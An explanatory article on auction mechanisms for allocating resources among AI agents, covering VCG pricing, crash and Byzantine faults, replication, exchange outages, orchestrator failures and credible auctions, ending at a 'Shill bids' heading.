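# Central auctioneers and decentralised mechanisms for allocating resources among AI agents: robustness and manipulation

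## What an auctioneer does and what decentralising it can mean

Resource allocation means deciding who gets what when several parties want the same things. In computing, the parties may be programs that compete for processor time, robots that divide up errands, or AI agents (programs that plan and act on someone's behalf) that buy data and services from one another. One way to decide is an auction, in which agents state what a resource is worth to them and a rule determines the winners and prices from these bids. The auctioneer is whoever collects the bids, applies the rule and announces the result. Researchers have long studied whether agents need an auctioneer at all, and what they gain or risk by doing without one.

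How far a bid can be trusted depends on whether the agents share a goal. The robots in a single warehouse do, so a robot's bid for an errand simply summarises how efficiently it could do the job. In a market, where each agent works for a different owner, an agent may have good reason to bid falsely.

### The allocation problem

*Allocating Scarce Resources*, a set of lecture slides for Michael Wooldridge's textbook on multiagent systems, lists physical objects, land-use rights, processor time and memory as resources that agents may have to share. An allocation gives each agent a set of resources, possibly empty, and no resource goes to two agents. An agent's value for a resource is the most it would pay for it. The slides distinguish private values, which do not depend on what the resource is worth to anyone else, from common values, where the resource is worth the same to every agent but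 each has only its own estimate of that worth. Most of the theory below assumes private values, which are the simpler case.

Suppose a computing cluster has two free slots to allocate among agents A, B and C. One slot is worth 10 to A, 7 to B and 4 to C, and a second slot is worth nothing to any of them. The welfare of an allocation is the sum of the values the agents get from it. Giving the slots to A and B yields 17, to A and C 14, and to B and C 11. The efficient allocation is the one with the largest welfare, so it gives the slots to A and B.

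The auctioneer does not know the three values, and charging each winner its own bid is a poor way to find them out. Under that rule, B has no reason to bid its full value of 7. It would like to bid just above 4, enough to beat C, but it does not know C's value and has to guess. William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) analyses this kind of bidding for a single item. With N bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each should bid (N − 1)/N of its value, so three bidders would each bid a third below their values. Because they all reduce their bids by the same fraction, the item still goes to the bidder that values it most. If the bidders differ in what their rivals know or expect about them, they reduce their bids by different fractions, and the item can go to a bidder that values it less.

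### Paying what the others lose

Vickrey's remedy was to stop a winner's own bid from setting its price. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With one slot for sale, A would win and pay 7. An agent that bids below its value cannot lower its price, and it risks losing a slot it could have bought for less than that value. If it bids above its value, the only extra slots it can win are those that cost more than they are worth to it.

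With two slots, the equivalent price is the first rejected bid, here C's 4, which both A and B pay. Vickrey distinguished this from charging everyone the last accepted bid, which would set the price at B's own bid of 7. B could then save almost 3 by bidding just above 4.

The general form of the idea is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which also bears the names of Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who extended Vickrey's work in the 1970s. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026) sets it out in three steps. Each agent reports its values; the auctioneer chooses the allocation $x^*$ with the largest reported welfare; and each agent pays the loss that its presence causes to the others:

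$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x) \; - \; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*)$$

The first term is the highest total value the others could get if agent $i$ were absent, and the second is the total they get with $i$ present. Without A, the slots would go to B and C, for a total of 11. With A present, B and C get a total of 7, so A pays the difference, 4. A and C would get 14 without B but get 10 with B present, so B also pays 4. C's presence doesn't change what A and B get, so C pays nothing. A gains 6 after payment, B gains 3, and the auctioneer collects 8. These amounts add up to the total welfare of 17.

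Truthful bidding is optimal, as B's case shows. B's gain is its true value for what it receives, minus its payment. By the payment formula, this equals B's true value plus the others' reported values in the chosen allocation, minus 14. B cannot influence the 14, which depends only on A's and C's bids. So B gains most from the allocation that maximises the rest of the expression, and the auctioneer chooses that allocation when B reports its true value of 7. B's gain is 7 + 10 − 14 = 3 when A and B win, 0 + 14 − 14 = 0 when A and C win, and 7 + 4 − 14 = −3 when B and C win. The argument does not assume that A and C are honest. A mechanism is truthful if, as here, no agent can gain by misreporting its value, whatever the others report.

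In these examples, lying never leaves an agent better off. If B bids 5, it still wins and still pays 4. If B bids 3, it loses the slot and its gain of 3. If C bids 8, it takes the slot from B, pays 7 for a slot worth 4 to it, and ends up 3 worse off than if it had bid truthfully.

The single price of 4 works only when each agent wants one slot, as Vickrey warned of his uniform price. Suppose A could use both slots and valued the second at 8. If everyone bid truthfully and the first rejected bid set a uniform price, A would win both slots at 7 each and gain 18 − 14 = 4. If A hid its interest in the second slot, it would win one slot at 4 and gain 6. The multi-unit version of Vickrey's auction removes this incentive. Under its rule, as *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) describes it, a winner pays, for each unit it wins, the rival bid that the unit displaces. A would then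 pay 7 + 4 = 11 for both slots and gain 7 by bidding truthfully, compared with 6 by hiding its demand.

VCG is truthful and efficient, and no truthful agent loses by taking part, but in general the payments do not balance. In a sale like the one above, money flows to the auctioneer. Vickrey found that an auctioneer who wants honest reports from both buyers and sellers must pay the sellers more than it collects from the buyers, and he thought the subsidy too large to justify. He also assumed throughout that bidders do not collude.

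VCG has been slow to move from theory into practice. *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) recounts that Google considered moving its search advertising to VCG in 2002. The company dropped the plan because its existing auction was growing fast and keeping its engineers busy, because VCG was harder to explain to advertisers, and because advertisers would have had to raise their bids. In late 2012 Google introduced a near-VCG auction for ads matched to the content of a web page. By 2014 Facebook was using VCG.

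### Why anyone proposes markets for AI agents

Advertisers already let software bid for them. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to trade on a far larger scale. In one of their scenarios, two AI personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for different users. One assistant gives way in return for virtual currency from the other, and can spend it on a request that its own user cares about more.

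Tomašev and colleagues argue against leaving such conflicts to a central planner mainly because of scale. The agents belong to many people and organisations, so perhaps nobody can see the state of the whole system, and combining everyone's preferences can easily exceed what a single coordination point can handle. They base this argument on earlier literature and do not measure where the limit lies. They also cite a result on traffic control in which planners who direct most of the vehicles cannot both keep every participant willing to take part and withstand competition, so the best welfare requires decentralised competition. They see markets and central oversight as compatible, and suggest that the two could work at different scales.

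Ordinary markets favour whoever has more money, so the paper adapts an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would start with the same amount of virtual currency, and the users' agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power, access to proprietary datasets and high-priority slots for running tasks. The aim is to pass Dworkin's envy test, which requires that no user prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own. The two-slot auction passes if each agent starts with 10 credits and values an unspent credit at 1. C keeps its 10 credits, while A has a slot and 6 credits left. C would value A's slot at 4 and the 6 credits at 6, which also totals 10, so C has no reason to swap.

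That calculation is optimistic, because the argument for truthful bidding assumes that agents can pay up to their full value and care about the money they keep. An agent with 6 credits cannot bid 10, and an agent whose credits expire gains nothing by leaving them unspent. Tomašev and colleagues raise a different worry, that agents with equal budgets may still be unequal bidders. They point to preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A more capable agent might also bid more cleverly or get more out of the same computing time. People without an agent would have no say in the auction, and somebody would still have to issue the credits and run it.

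### The auctioneer's separate jobs

An auctioneer does several jobs, and each can go wrong separately. It first decides which agents to admit. C never wins a slot, but its presence sets the price, so A and B would pay nothing if the auctioneer turned C away. An agent might also enter a second time at this stage under an invented name.

Somebody then has to receive the bids, keep them sealed until the deadline and leave none out. Vickrey worried that a seller who could read the bids might plant a late one just below the highest, so he proposed that a trustworthy holder certify all the bids and deliver them to the seller together. He also proposed showing the winner the second-highest bid, as evidence that the price comes from a genuine offer.

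Picking the winners of two identical slots only requires sorting three numbers. Choosing winners becomes hard when agents bid on bundles, for example because an agent wants a processor only together with a particular dataset. Airiau notes in *Allocating goods* that the problem is then NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. To set VCG payments, the auctioneer must solve the problem once with all the agents and again with each agent left out. In the example, that makes four problems, with answers of 17, 11, 14 and 17.

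The last job is to enforce the result by letting only A and B onto the machines and collecting 4 from each.

One party need not do all of this. *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* (Parkes and Shneidman, 2004) gives the heavy computation to the bidders and keeps a centre that selects and enforces the outcome. It also shows why a careless division of the work fails. Suppose the auctioneer asks B to work out how much A and C could get in B's absence. If B reports 10 instead of the correct 14 and nobody checks, its payment falls from 4 to nothing. The proof of truthfulness depends on B having no influence over that number, which B now computes itself. Bidders in an ordinary VCG auction can lie only about their value, but bidders who help run the auction can also alter the messages they pass on or do their share of the computation incorrectly.

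### Three things people mean by decentralised

"Decentralised" can describe where a system computes, who controls it, or where information and planning sit.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, distinguished the first two in a 2017 essay that the Foundation for Economic Education republished as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. Architectural decentralisation is about how many physical computers a system runs on and how many of them can break down at once without stopping it. Political decentralisation is about how many people or organisations control those computers. For example, a content delivery network is architecturally decentralised but politically centralised, because a single owner controls the many machines that store copies of web pages around the world.

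The third sense is older than computer networks. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) describes the dispute over economic planning as one about whether a single authority should plan for the whole system or many people should plan for themselves. Hayek thought the answer depends mainly on which approach makes fuller use of the knowledge people already have. In the example of the two slots, the question is how much the agents must reveal about their numbers, 10, 7 and 4.

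The arrangements below allocate the same two slots and differ in one or more of these respects.

| Arrangement | Where it computes | Who controls it | Where information and planning sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's server takes sealed bids | One machine | One company | The auctioneer sees every bid and plans the allocation |
| The same server raises a price until only two agents remain | One machine | One company | The agents keep most of their values to themselves |
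| The company runs copies of the server in five data centres | Many machines | One company | The auctioneer sees every bid and plans the allocation |
| Five companies run the sealed-bid auction jointly | Many machines | Five companies | The operators plan jointly; who sees the bids depends on the design |
| A, B and C trade slots in pairs | The agents' own machines | The agents' owners | Each agent plans for itself |

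The second row shows that a system can be centralised in some senses but not in others. The price rises to 4, C drops out, and the auctioneer never learns that a slot was worth 10 to A or 7 to B. Much of the information therefore stays with the agents, even though the hardware and ownership are fully centralised.

Decentralising computation does not by itself prevent manipulation either. Petcu, Faltings and Parkes, in *BB-M-DPOP*, describe two families of methods that developed separately. Distributed optimisation algorithms find the efficient allocation without a central authority but are open to manipulation. Incentive-compatible mechanisms, in which participants do best by being honest, prevent manipulation but need central computation. Their own protocol, M-DPOP, combines the two approaches. Adding machines does not always make a system more reliable, either. Buterin's essay warns of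 common-mode failure, in which every machine runs the same software and a single bug makes them all fail.

The essay's remaining test, for what Buterin calls logical decentralisation, is whether both halves of a system would keep working if it were cut in half. An auction does badly on this test. Suppose a network failure separates A and B from C, and each side believes it has both slots to allocate. The two slots then go to three agents. If each side instead sells only one slot, the slots go to A and C, and welfare drops from 17 to 14. However many machines and owners take part, they have to agree on one result, which requires a consensus protocol, a procedure by which separate machines reach the same value by exchanging messages.

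### Crashes, arbitrary behaviour and self-interest

Participants can also fail the others in different ways. In a crash fault, a participant stops responding but never sends a false message. For example, B bids 7 and then goes silent, and its slot goes unused. In a Byzantine fault, a participant may do anything. B might tell A that it bid 7 and tell C that it bid 3, so that C believes its own bid has won. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues) 
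counts broken and misconfigured machines as Byzantine, as well as malicious ones. It puts selfish machines, which depart from the protocol to benefit themselves, in a separate category. In this third kind of failure, strategic deviation, a participant breaks the rules only when it gains by doing so.

In a cooperating team, the first two kinds of fault are the main concern. The robots in a warehouse usually have one owner and software written for a common purpose, so none of them gains by overstating how well placed it is for a task. But their batteries can run out, their radios can drop messages, and an intruder may take one over. Markets have these faults too, but they also have participants that work correctly and whose owners want them to win. Aiyer and colleagues therefore argue that a service spanning several administrative domains, where different organisations run the machines, has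 to tolerate both Byzantine and selfish behaviour.

A defence against one kind of failure may be useless against another. Protocols that withstand Byzantine faults generally assume that only a limited share of the participants misbehave, but every participant has a reason to lie when lying is profitable. Truthful pricing, in turn, works only on agents that respond to prices. If a software error makes C bid 100, VCG awards it a slot and charges it 7. A's price rises from 4 to 7, B gets nothing, and welfare falls to 14, even though A and B bid honestly and the auctioneer followed every rule.

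## When the auctioneer stops: crashes, overload and backups

If the auctioneer crashes, A, B and C can get nothing even if they all bid honestly. How much they lose depends on when the auctioneer crashes and whether anyone can use the two slots without it.

### What a crash costs at each stage

Suppose the auctioneer crashes before bidding opens, and only it can let agents onto the cluster. Both slots stay empty, and welfare falls from 17 to 0. If the cluster instead admitted the first two agents to ask whenever the auctioneer failed to respond, and each pair was equally likely to come first, welfare would be 17, 14 or 11, which averages 14. So 14 of the 17 lost comes from making the auctioneer the only way in, and 3 from losing its ability to pick the agents that value the slots most. This default rule does much worse when many low-value agents also want slots. If a hundred more agents each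 valued a slot at 1, handing out the slots at random would yield about 2.3 on average.

A crash after bidding closes can also erase the bids. The auctioneer then has to restart and collect them again while the processors sit idle. Suppose the slots last ten hours, the agents gain value evenly over that time and the restart takes two hours. The delay loses a fifth of the welfare, or 3.4, even if the second round of bidding goes perfectly. An auctioneer that saved the bids to disk can skip the second round, because the same bids always give the same winners and prices.

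If the auctioneer crashes while announcing the result, the agents may disagree about what it was. Suppose the auctioneer tells A that it has won and crashes before telling B. A starts work, the other slot stays idle, and welfare is 10. If the auctioneer then restarts with no record of the award, it will offer both slots again, and B and C may win them while A still occupies one. It therefore needs to save the result before telling anyone. Once A and B are on their machines, a crash no longer affects welfare, but the auctioneer may never collect the 8 it is owed.

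### Overload and broken connections

An auctioneer can also fail by falling behind. If it can process 100 bids a second and 120 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a second, and after a minute a new bid has to wait 12 seconds. When agents bid on bundles, computing the winners and payments usually limits the auctioneer more than handling incoming bids does. If it hasn't finished by the time the slots become free, the effect is much the same as a crash.

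In March 2015 a software fault overloaded part of NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of the New York Stock Exchange. *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2018), a settled enforcement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, describes what happened. One program got stuck in a loop while processing a single trading order and sent 212 million unwanted messages to the program that publishes market data. Staff tried for about 20 minutes to clear the queue, then decided to suspend Arca's own trading in the 134 affected securities. They ran the wrong procedure and halted trading in those securities on every exchange, because Arca could do this with one message even though the other exchanges were working normally.

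A broken connection can be harder to notice than a crash. If B's link to the auctioneer fails, the auctioneer receives only two bids for two slots, just as it would if B did not want a slot. It gives the slots to A and C, for a welfare of 14, and charges them nothing because there is no third bid.

### Copies of the bid log

The standard remedy for crashes is replication. Several machines keep the same log, a numbered list of every bid and decision, and the auction continues as long as a majority of the machines are running and can reach one another. Paxos and Raft are well-known consensus protocols for keeping the copies of the log consistent.

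A typical design with three machines makes one of them the leader. When B bids 7, the leader gives the bid the next number in the log and sends it to the other two. The leader confirms the bid to B once two of the three machines, itself included, have saved it. If the leader then crashes, at least one of the remaining two has B's bid, and the protocol lets only a machine with every confirmed bid take over. The new leader applies the same rule to the same bids, so A and B still win at a price of 4.

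Requiring a majority also prevents the slots from being sold twice when the network splits. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one machine, so two disconnected parts of the network cannot both have a majority. If one of the three machines loses contact with the other two, it stops and they carry on. An agent that can reach only the stopped machine loses its chance to bid.

The gain in reliability is easy to calculate if failures are independent, meaning that one machine's failure makes another's no more likely. Let each machine be up a fraction $p$ of the time. All three are up with probability $p^3$ and exactly two with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, so a majority is up with probability

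$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.99$ this gives 0.970299 + 0.029403 = 0.999702, or about 99.97%. A single machine would be down for about 88 hours a year, while a group of three would lack a working majority for about 2.6 hours. Two machines are worse than one, because a majority of two requires both, and both are up only 98.01% of the time. In general, it takes $2f + 1$ machines to survive $f$ crashes at once.

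Running copies of the auctioneer does not prevent overload, because each copy has to process every bid. The leader also has to pass the bids on to the others, so three machines handle no more bids than one.

### Failures that hit every copy

Real systems rarely have fully independent failures. Buterin warned about shared software, where a malformed bid that crashes one copy will crash the others when they reach the same entry in the log. Copies in one building share its power and cooling, and copies rented from one cloud company can all go down if that company makes a mistake in its settings. AI systems may also share a model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for agents built on similar models that fail on the same inputs. For example, three orchestrators that run on one model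 might all misread the same request.

Even a small shared cause can account for most of the system's downtime. Suppose each machine is still down 1% of the time, but a tenth of that downtime comes from a fault that hits all of them at once.

| Machines | Needed for a majority | Hours down per year, independent failures | Hours down per year, a tenth of downtime shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
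| 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.1 | 8.8 |

With the shared fault, going from three machines to five cuts downtime by only about two hours a year. Adding more machines can't bring the total below 8.76 hours, because the shared fault alone causes that much downtime. Moving some of the machines to another building, or running different software on them, would help more than adding copies.

### Two exchange outages

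Exchanges do an auctioneer's work on a large scale, collecting and matching offers to buy and sell. CME Group is one of the largest exchanges for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of oil or an interest rate. Its markets stopped on the night of 27 November 2025 and stayed down for about ten hours, according to *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). The month before, customers had traded an average of more than 26 million contracts a day.

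The fault was in the cooling at a single data centre, which CME rents from CyrusOne. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that CyrusOne blamed staff and contractors for not draining the cooling towers properly before freezing weather. CME said that the first attempts at repair made things worse and that several chillers eventually failed. Spare chillers protect much less against a mistake in running the whole system than against the breakdown of one chiller.

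CME also had a backup site near New York but chose not to use it, because its information pointed to a short outage. According to a confidential report cited in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), CyrusOne first told clients of a problem at 4:19 that morning, Chicago time. In a system that works by majority vote, the surviving machines take over automatically, but with one main site and one backup, someone has to guess how long the fault will last and decide whether switching is worth the disruption.

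Until that week, CME automatically cancelled customers' long-standing orders whenever it switched to its backup site. On 23 November, four days before the outage, it changed this for futures and options, so that these orders would survive a switch and keep their priority in the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell (CME Group, 2025). The backup site therefore needs its own copy of those orders, much as a replica needs the log of bids.

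Traders who wanted to close their positions had to wait, because they could not do so elsewhere. Bank of America analysts, quoted in The DESK's *CME Group outage boosts FMX’s case, BofA says*, pointed out that a position opened on CME's exchange has to go through CME's own clearing house, which settles the trades, and that traders can close it only through CME's exchange. WatersTechnology's *CME’s Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading* (2026) lists further major outages in January and February 2026, and reports that CME's clearing house had seven outages in 2025, totalling 16 hours and 50 minutes. That is an availability of about 99.8% measured over every hour of the year, lower than three independent machines would achieve if each were up 99% of the time.

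The New York Stock Exchange had a very different outage on 8 July 2015, when it suspended trading for 3 hours and 38 minutes. Investors kept trading NYSE-listed shares on other exchanges, especially Nasdaq. The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) puts that day's trading in those shares at $87.3 billion, well within the daily range of $65 billion to $126 billion for the first seven months of the year.

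During the suspension, NYSE-listed shares traded in normal volume elsewhere but at less favourable prices, although the SEC's chair, White (2015), said that day in *Statement on NYSE* that they were continuing to trade normally. Around the start of the suspension, the average gap between the best buying and selling prices widened by 47% for NYSE-listed shares, compared with 1.7% for Nasdaq-listed ones. The value of shares on offer at the best prices fell by 20%. The gap widened most in percentage terms for smaller companies. NYSE had more often been the only exchange offering the best price in little-traded shares, so these were the most exposed to its suspension.

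NYSE also cancelled all orders still open from before the halt (Fortune, 2015). Like CME ten years later, it had a recovery site but did not use it. Markets Media reported that NYSE stayed off the site because traders would have had to re-route their orders to Chicago.

The 47 minutes before the suspension may have caused more trouble than the suspension itself. The SEC's enforcement order describes connection faults that spread to 22 of the exchange's 25 main trading units. Many customers could no longer reach the offers on display, yet NYSE kept labelling them as available for automatic trading. Under US rules, other exchanges generally must not trade at a worse price than such an offer, so an unreachable offer might still hinder trades elsewhere. Some other trading venues began to bypass NYSE within six minutes of the first alerts. A partly failed auctioneer can thus obstruct working ones,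 so a complete stop may do less harm.

The comparison between the two outages is imperfect because CME's came on a quiet holiday night and involved different products. But the main reason for the contrast is fairly clear. An investor can buy a share on one exchange and sell it on another, while a CME position ties the trader to CME. Similarly, a second auctioneer would help A, B and C only if the cluster accepted its awards. The two auctioneers would also need a way to avoid selling the same slot twice while both were running.

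### AI orchestrators that crash

Many AI agent systems use an orchestrator instead of an auctioneer. This central agent plans a job and assigns its parts to other agents. The agents usually cooperate, so the orchestrator can assign work without bids or prices, but the whole system can still stop if the orchestrator crashes.

Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *PANDA*, describe a system that can recover from such crashes. Each agent regularly pings another, which means sending it a short message that calls for a reply. If no reply comes, the agent asks several others to try, and if they fail too, it declares the silent agent dead after a timeout. With reliable message delivery, the expected time to detect a crash is

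$$T \cdot \frac{e}{e-1} \approx 1.58\,T$$

where $T$ is the time between rounds of pings. The formula comes from choosing targets at random. In a large group, the chance that at least one agent pings the dead one in any given round is $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, so the average wait is 1/0.63 rounds. False alarms can happen, and an agent that learns of its own removal simply announces itself again.

An orchestrator can protect against its own crash by saving a checkpoint to one or more other agents. The checkpoint contains the plan, the finished parts and their outputs, and a list of the parts still under way. If the orchestrator crashes, the agent holding the checkpoint starts a replacement from there instead of from the beginning. Keeping one copy uses fewer resources than a majority but gives weaker protection. If its holder mistakes a slow orchestrator for a crashed one, two orchestrators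 may hand out the same work. On a research question this wastes some computing time, but in an auction they could sell the two slots twice.

Laws and Nita-Rotaru tested three forms of PANDA: one with an orchestrator, one that passes the work along a chain of agents, and one in which the agents vote on a shared plan. Teams with ten worker agents, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, answered questions that require facts from two Wikipedia pages. At least one agent crashed in every task. All three forms of PANDA finished every task, while three earlier systems (Magentic-One, AgentNet and Internet of Agents) finished none.

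Every task in the test includes a crash, so a system that cannot replace a crashed agent scores zero. The test therefore shows whether a system has a recovery mechanism, but little about how often it would fail in ordinary use. The results also show that removing the central planner is not enough to survive crashes. AgentNet plans without a central orchestrator and finished no tasks, while the version of PANDA with an orchestrator finished them all because it could recover.

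A task counted as finished if the system produced an answer, right or wrong. With crashes, PANDA with an orchestrator scored 72.3 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, close to its 74.1 without crashes. When each agent could search only half of Wikipedia, it scored higher with crashes (68.1) than without (54.6), perhaps because a replacement agent sometimes had access to the other half. The results do not separate crashes of the orchestrator from crashes of its workers, so they do not show how much the checkpoint contributes.

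### Wrong decisions and dishonest owners

An orchestrator can also keep running but make bad decisions. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, examined failed tasks in four agent systems and labelled each cause by hand. They traced an average of 67.7% of failures to the orchestrator, and 79% in an information-retrieval system. These were errors in planning or in choosing an agent, so a backup machine would not have prevented them.

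The two-thirds figure probably doesn't hold for all such systems. The orchestrators ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Zhu and colleagues also note that an orchestrator often absorbs its workers' mistakes, which adds to its load and makes its share of the failures look larger. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that failures are hard to trace to their source because errors spread from agent to agent.

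One explanation for the errors is a kind of overload. The orchestrator has to read the request and everything its workers send back, and this record keeps growing. Zhu and colleagues measure how uncertain the orchestrator is about which agent to call at step $t$, and fit the curve

$$\bar H(t) = A e^{-\gamma t}\sin(\omega t + \phi) + \beta \ln(t+1) + H_0$$

The first term represents the search for a plan, which swings between options before settling. The second grows with the length of the record, and $H_0$ is a fixed baseline. The curve fits well, but it has six adjustable parameters and the main fits cover six steps, so a good fit is weak evidence for the explanation. A direct comparison provides stronger evidence. When the researchers set GPT-5 to reason less, it used about 69% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and its share of correct steps rose from 25% to 30%. They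 suggest that more thinking had left it with less attention for the instructions and the workers' reports.

Running the same decision again does not necessarily help. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in a chain of calculations performed by Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a tool failed, the model always recovered by doing the calculation itself. It never recovered from a corrupted earlier result, contradictory outputs or an action taken too early, and retrying only delayed the discovery of these faults. The faults were still in place during the retries, so the test made success unlikely. But replicas also repeat a decision with the fault still in place. If a corrupted log entry gives C's bid as 100, every replica will award C a slot.

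Voting among separate orchestrators also has limits, because a majority improves on its members only when each is right more than half the time. In a benchmark of 679 tasks, the best orchestrator that Zhu and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 44%, though newer models should do better. With $p = 0.44$, three independent orchestrators would form a correct majority about 41% of the time, which is less often than one would be right alone.

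Replication also does not protect bidders against the owner of the machines. If one company runs all three copies and adds a bid after the deadline, every copy records the bid and computes the same inflated price, so the copies still agree. Spreading them over five data centres does not help, because the company still controls all the software. Bidders need a way to check the auctioneer's work themselves, or operators who do not all answer to the same owner.

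## When the auctioneer cheats: invented bids and credible auctions

An auctioneer that keeps the payments can increase them by inventing bids. In the two-slot auction, A, B and C bid 10, 7 and 4, so A and B should each pay 4. Suppose the auctioneer reads the bids, adds a bid of 6 from an agent that does not exist, and charges A and B 6 each. Its revenue rises from 8 to 12. Neither A nor B can tell, because a real bid of 6 would have led to the same price. Even if A, B and C told each other their bids, they could not rule out a fourth bidder.

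The slots still go to A and B, so welfare stays at 17 and the fraud only transfers money from them to the auctioneer. If A and B never compare prices, the auctioneer can take more by reporting a different invented bid to each. It can charge A just under 10 and B just under 7, and so collect almost all 17. Agents that expect this will bid as if winners paid their own bids, and a slot may then go to an agent that values it less than a losing bidder does.

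### What makes an auction credible

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) ask which auctions give the auctioneer no reason to cheat. In their model, the auctioneer talks to each bidder separately, and a bidder knows only what was said in that conversation, whether it won and what it paid. The auctioneer may break the announced rules only if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, meaning that some set of bids by the others would have led the bidder to see the same things under the rules. Akbarpour and Li call such a deviation safe. An auction is credible if no safe deviation earns the auctioneer more, on average, than following the rules.

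The invented bid of 6 is a safe deviation, so the truthful auction of the two slots is not credible. Akbarpour and Li quote a man who ran second-price auctions in Connecticut. He admitted charging a trusting elderly customer the full amount of his mail-in bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. Cheating is harder when bidders share information, because the auctioneer's story must then fit everything they have seen between them. The auctioneer cannot cheat this way if all the bidders announce their bids publicly at the same moment.

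The paper's main result is a trilemma about optimal auctions, meaning those that maximise expected revenue, which are not necessarily efficient. An optimal auction in which only winners pay cannot take sealed bids in a single round, be truthful and be credible all at once, but it can have any two of these properties. A second-price auction is truthful and needs one round, a first-price auction is credible and needs one round, and an ascending auction is truthful and credible.

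The conflict arises because a winner's price in an optimal, truthful, sealed-bid auction has to depend on the other bids. The winner doesn't see those bids, so the auctioneer can charge the highest price that some plausible set of bids would justify.

A first-price auction removes this freedom, because each bidder knows when it bids what it will pay if it wins. If A bids 8 and the auctioneer charges 9, A knows something is wrong. But B must again guess how far above 4 it needs to bid.

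In an ascending auction, the auctioneer never learns how high the winners would have gone, so every invented bid risks losing a sale. After C drops out at 4, the auctioneer could pretend C is still bidding and raise the price to 6. A and B would both stay in, but the auctioneer does not know that. If B's value were 5, B would quit and its slot would go unsold.

Whether the gamble pays depends on the reserve price, the lowest price the auctioneer accepts. Suppose the auctioneer believes that values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Once C has quit at 4, each remaining agent will accept a price $p$ with probability $(10-p)/6$, so the auctioneer expects to earn

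$$\frac{p\,(10-p)}{6}$$

from each. That is 4 at a price of 4, about 4.17 at 5, and 4 again at 6. The auctioneer therefore gains by faking bids up to 5. If the auction had opened with a reserve of 5, there would be nothing left to gain. Raising the price from 5 to 6 would earn 4.8 per agent on average instead of a certain 5.

The ascending auction is thus credible only with the reserve that maximises revenue, and this reserve can reduce welfare. If B's value were 4.5, a reserve of 5 would leave empty a slot that either B or C could use. When empty slots cost nothing to fill, efficiency requires selling them at any price, but an auctioneer that promises to do so has a reason to break its promise. Akbarpour and Li's *Supplement to "Credible Auctions"* (2020) extends the credible ascending format to sales of several items, including the two-slot case.

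### Assumptions, and what happens when costs are private

These results assume that each bidder's value is private and independent of the others', and that the auctioneer cares only about revenue and has no use for an unsold item. The simplest versions also assume that all values come from the same distribution and that this distribution is regular. To define this, let $F(v)$ be the probability that a value is at most $v$, and let $f(v)$ be the corresponding density. A distribution is regular if the virtual value

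$$\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}$$

rises with $v$. Roughly, this is the revenue that the auctioneer gains by also selling to bidders with value $v$, after allowing for the lower price it must then offer to those with higher values. In the example it equals $2v - 10$, which is zero at the best reserve, 5. If bidders' distributions differ, a modified ascending auction that raises prices faster for some bidders than for others is still credible.

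Credibility can depend on the assumption about unsold items. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, let the seller have a private cost, such as the value of a house to its current owner. A computing cluster's operator also has such a cost if it could run its own jobs on an unsold slot. The best reserve price then depends on this cost, which bidders cannot check, and even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible.

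In their example, two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. A seller with zero cost should set a reserve of 1, and a bidder with value 2 then bids 5/3. A seller with a cost of 0.7 should set a reserve of 2. If a zero-cost seller already has a bid of 5/3 from the first bidder, it can tell the second bidder that the reserve is 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller accepts the first bid. The seller earns about 1.83 on average, compared with 1.67 for following the rules. The second bidder sees nothing suspicious, because a seller with a cost of 0.7 would have set the same reserve.

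A common reserve of 2 would have avoided the problem in this example without losing revenue. When costs and values can lie anywhere in a range, Banchio and colleagues prove that no optimal auction with one round of sealed bids is credible. The optimal ascending auction is still credible. Announcing the reserve publicly also restores the first-price auction's credibility, although the seller may be able to collude with a bidder before the announcement.

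The table adds the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it.

| Optimal auction | One sealed round | Truthful | Credible | Credible if the seller's cost is private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes | No, unless the reserve is public |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch | No | No | Yes | Not always |

### Shill bids

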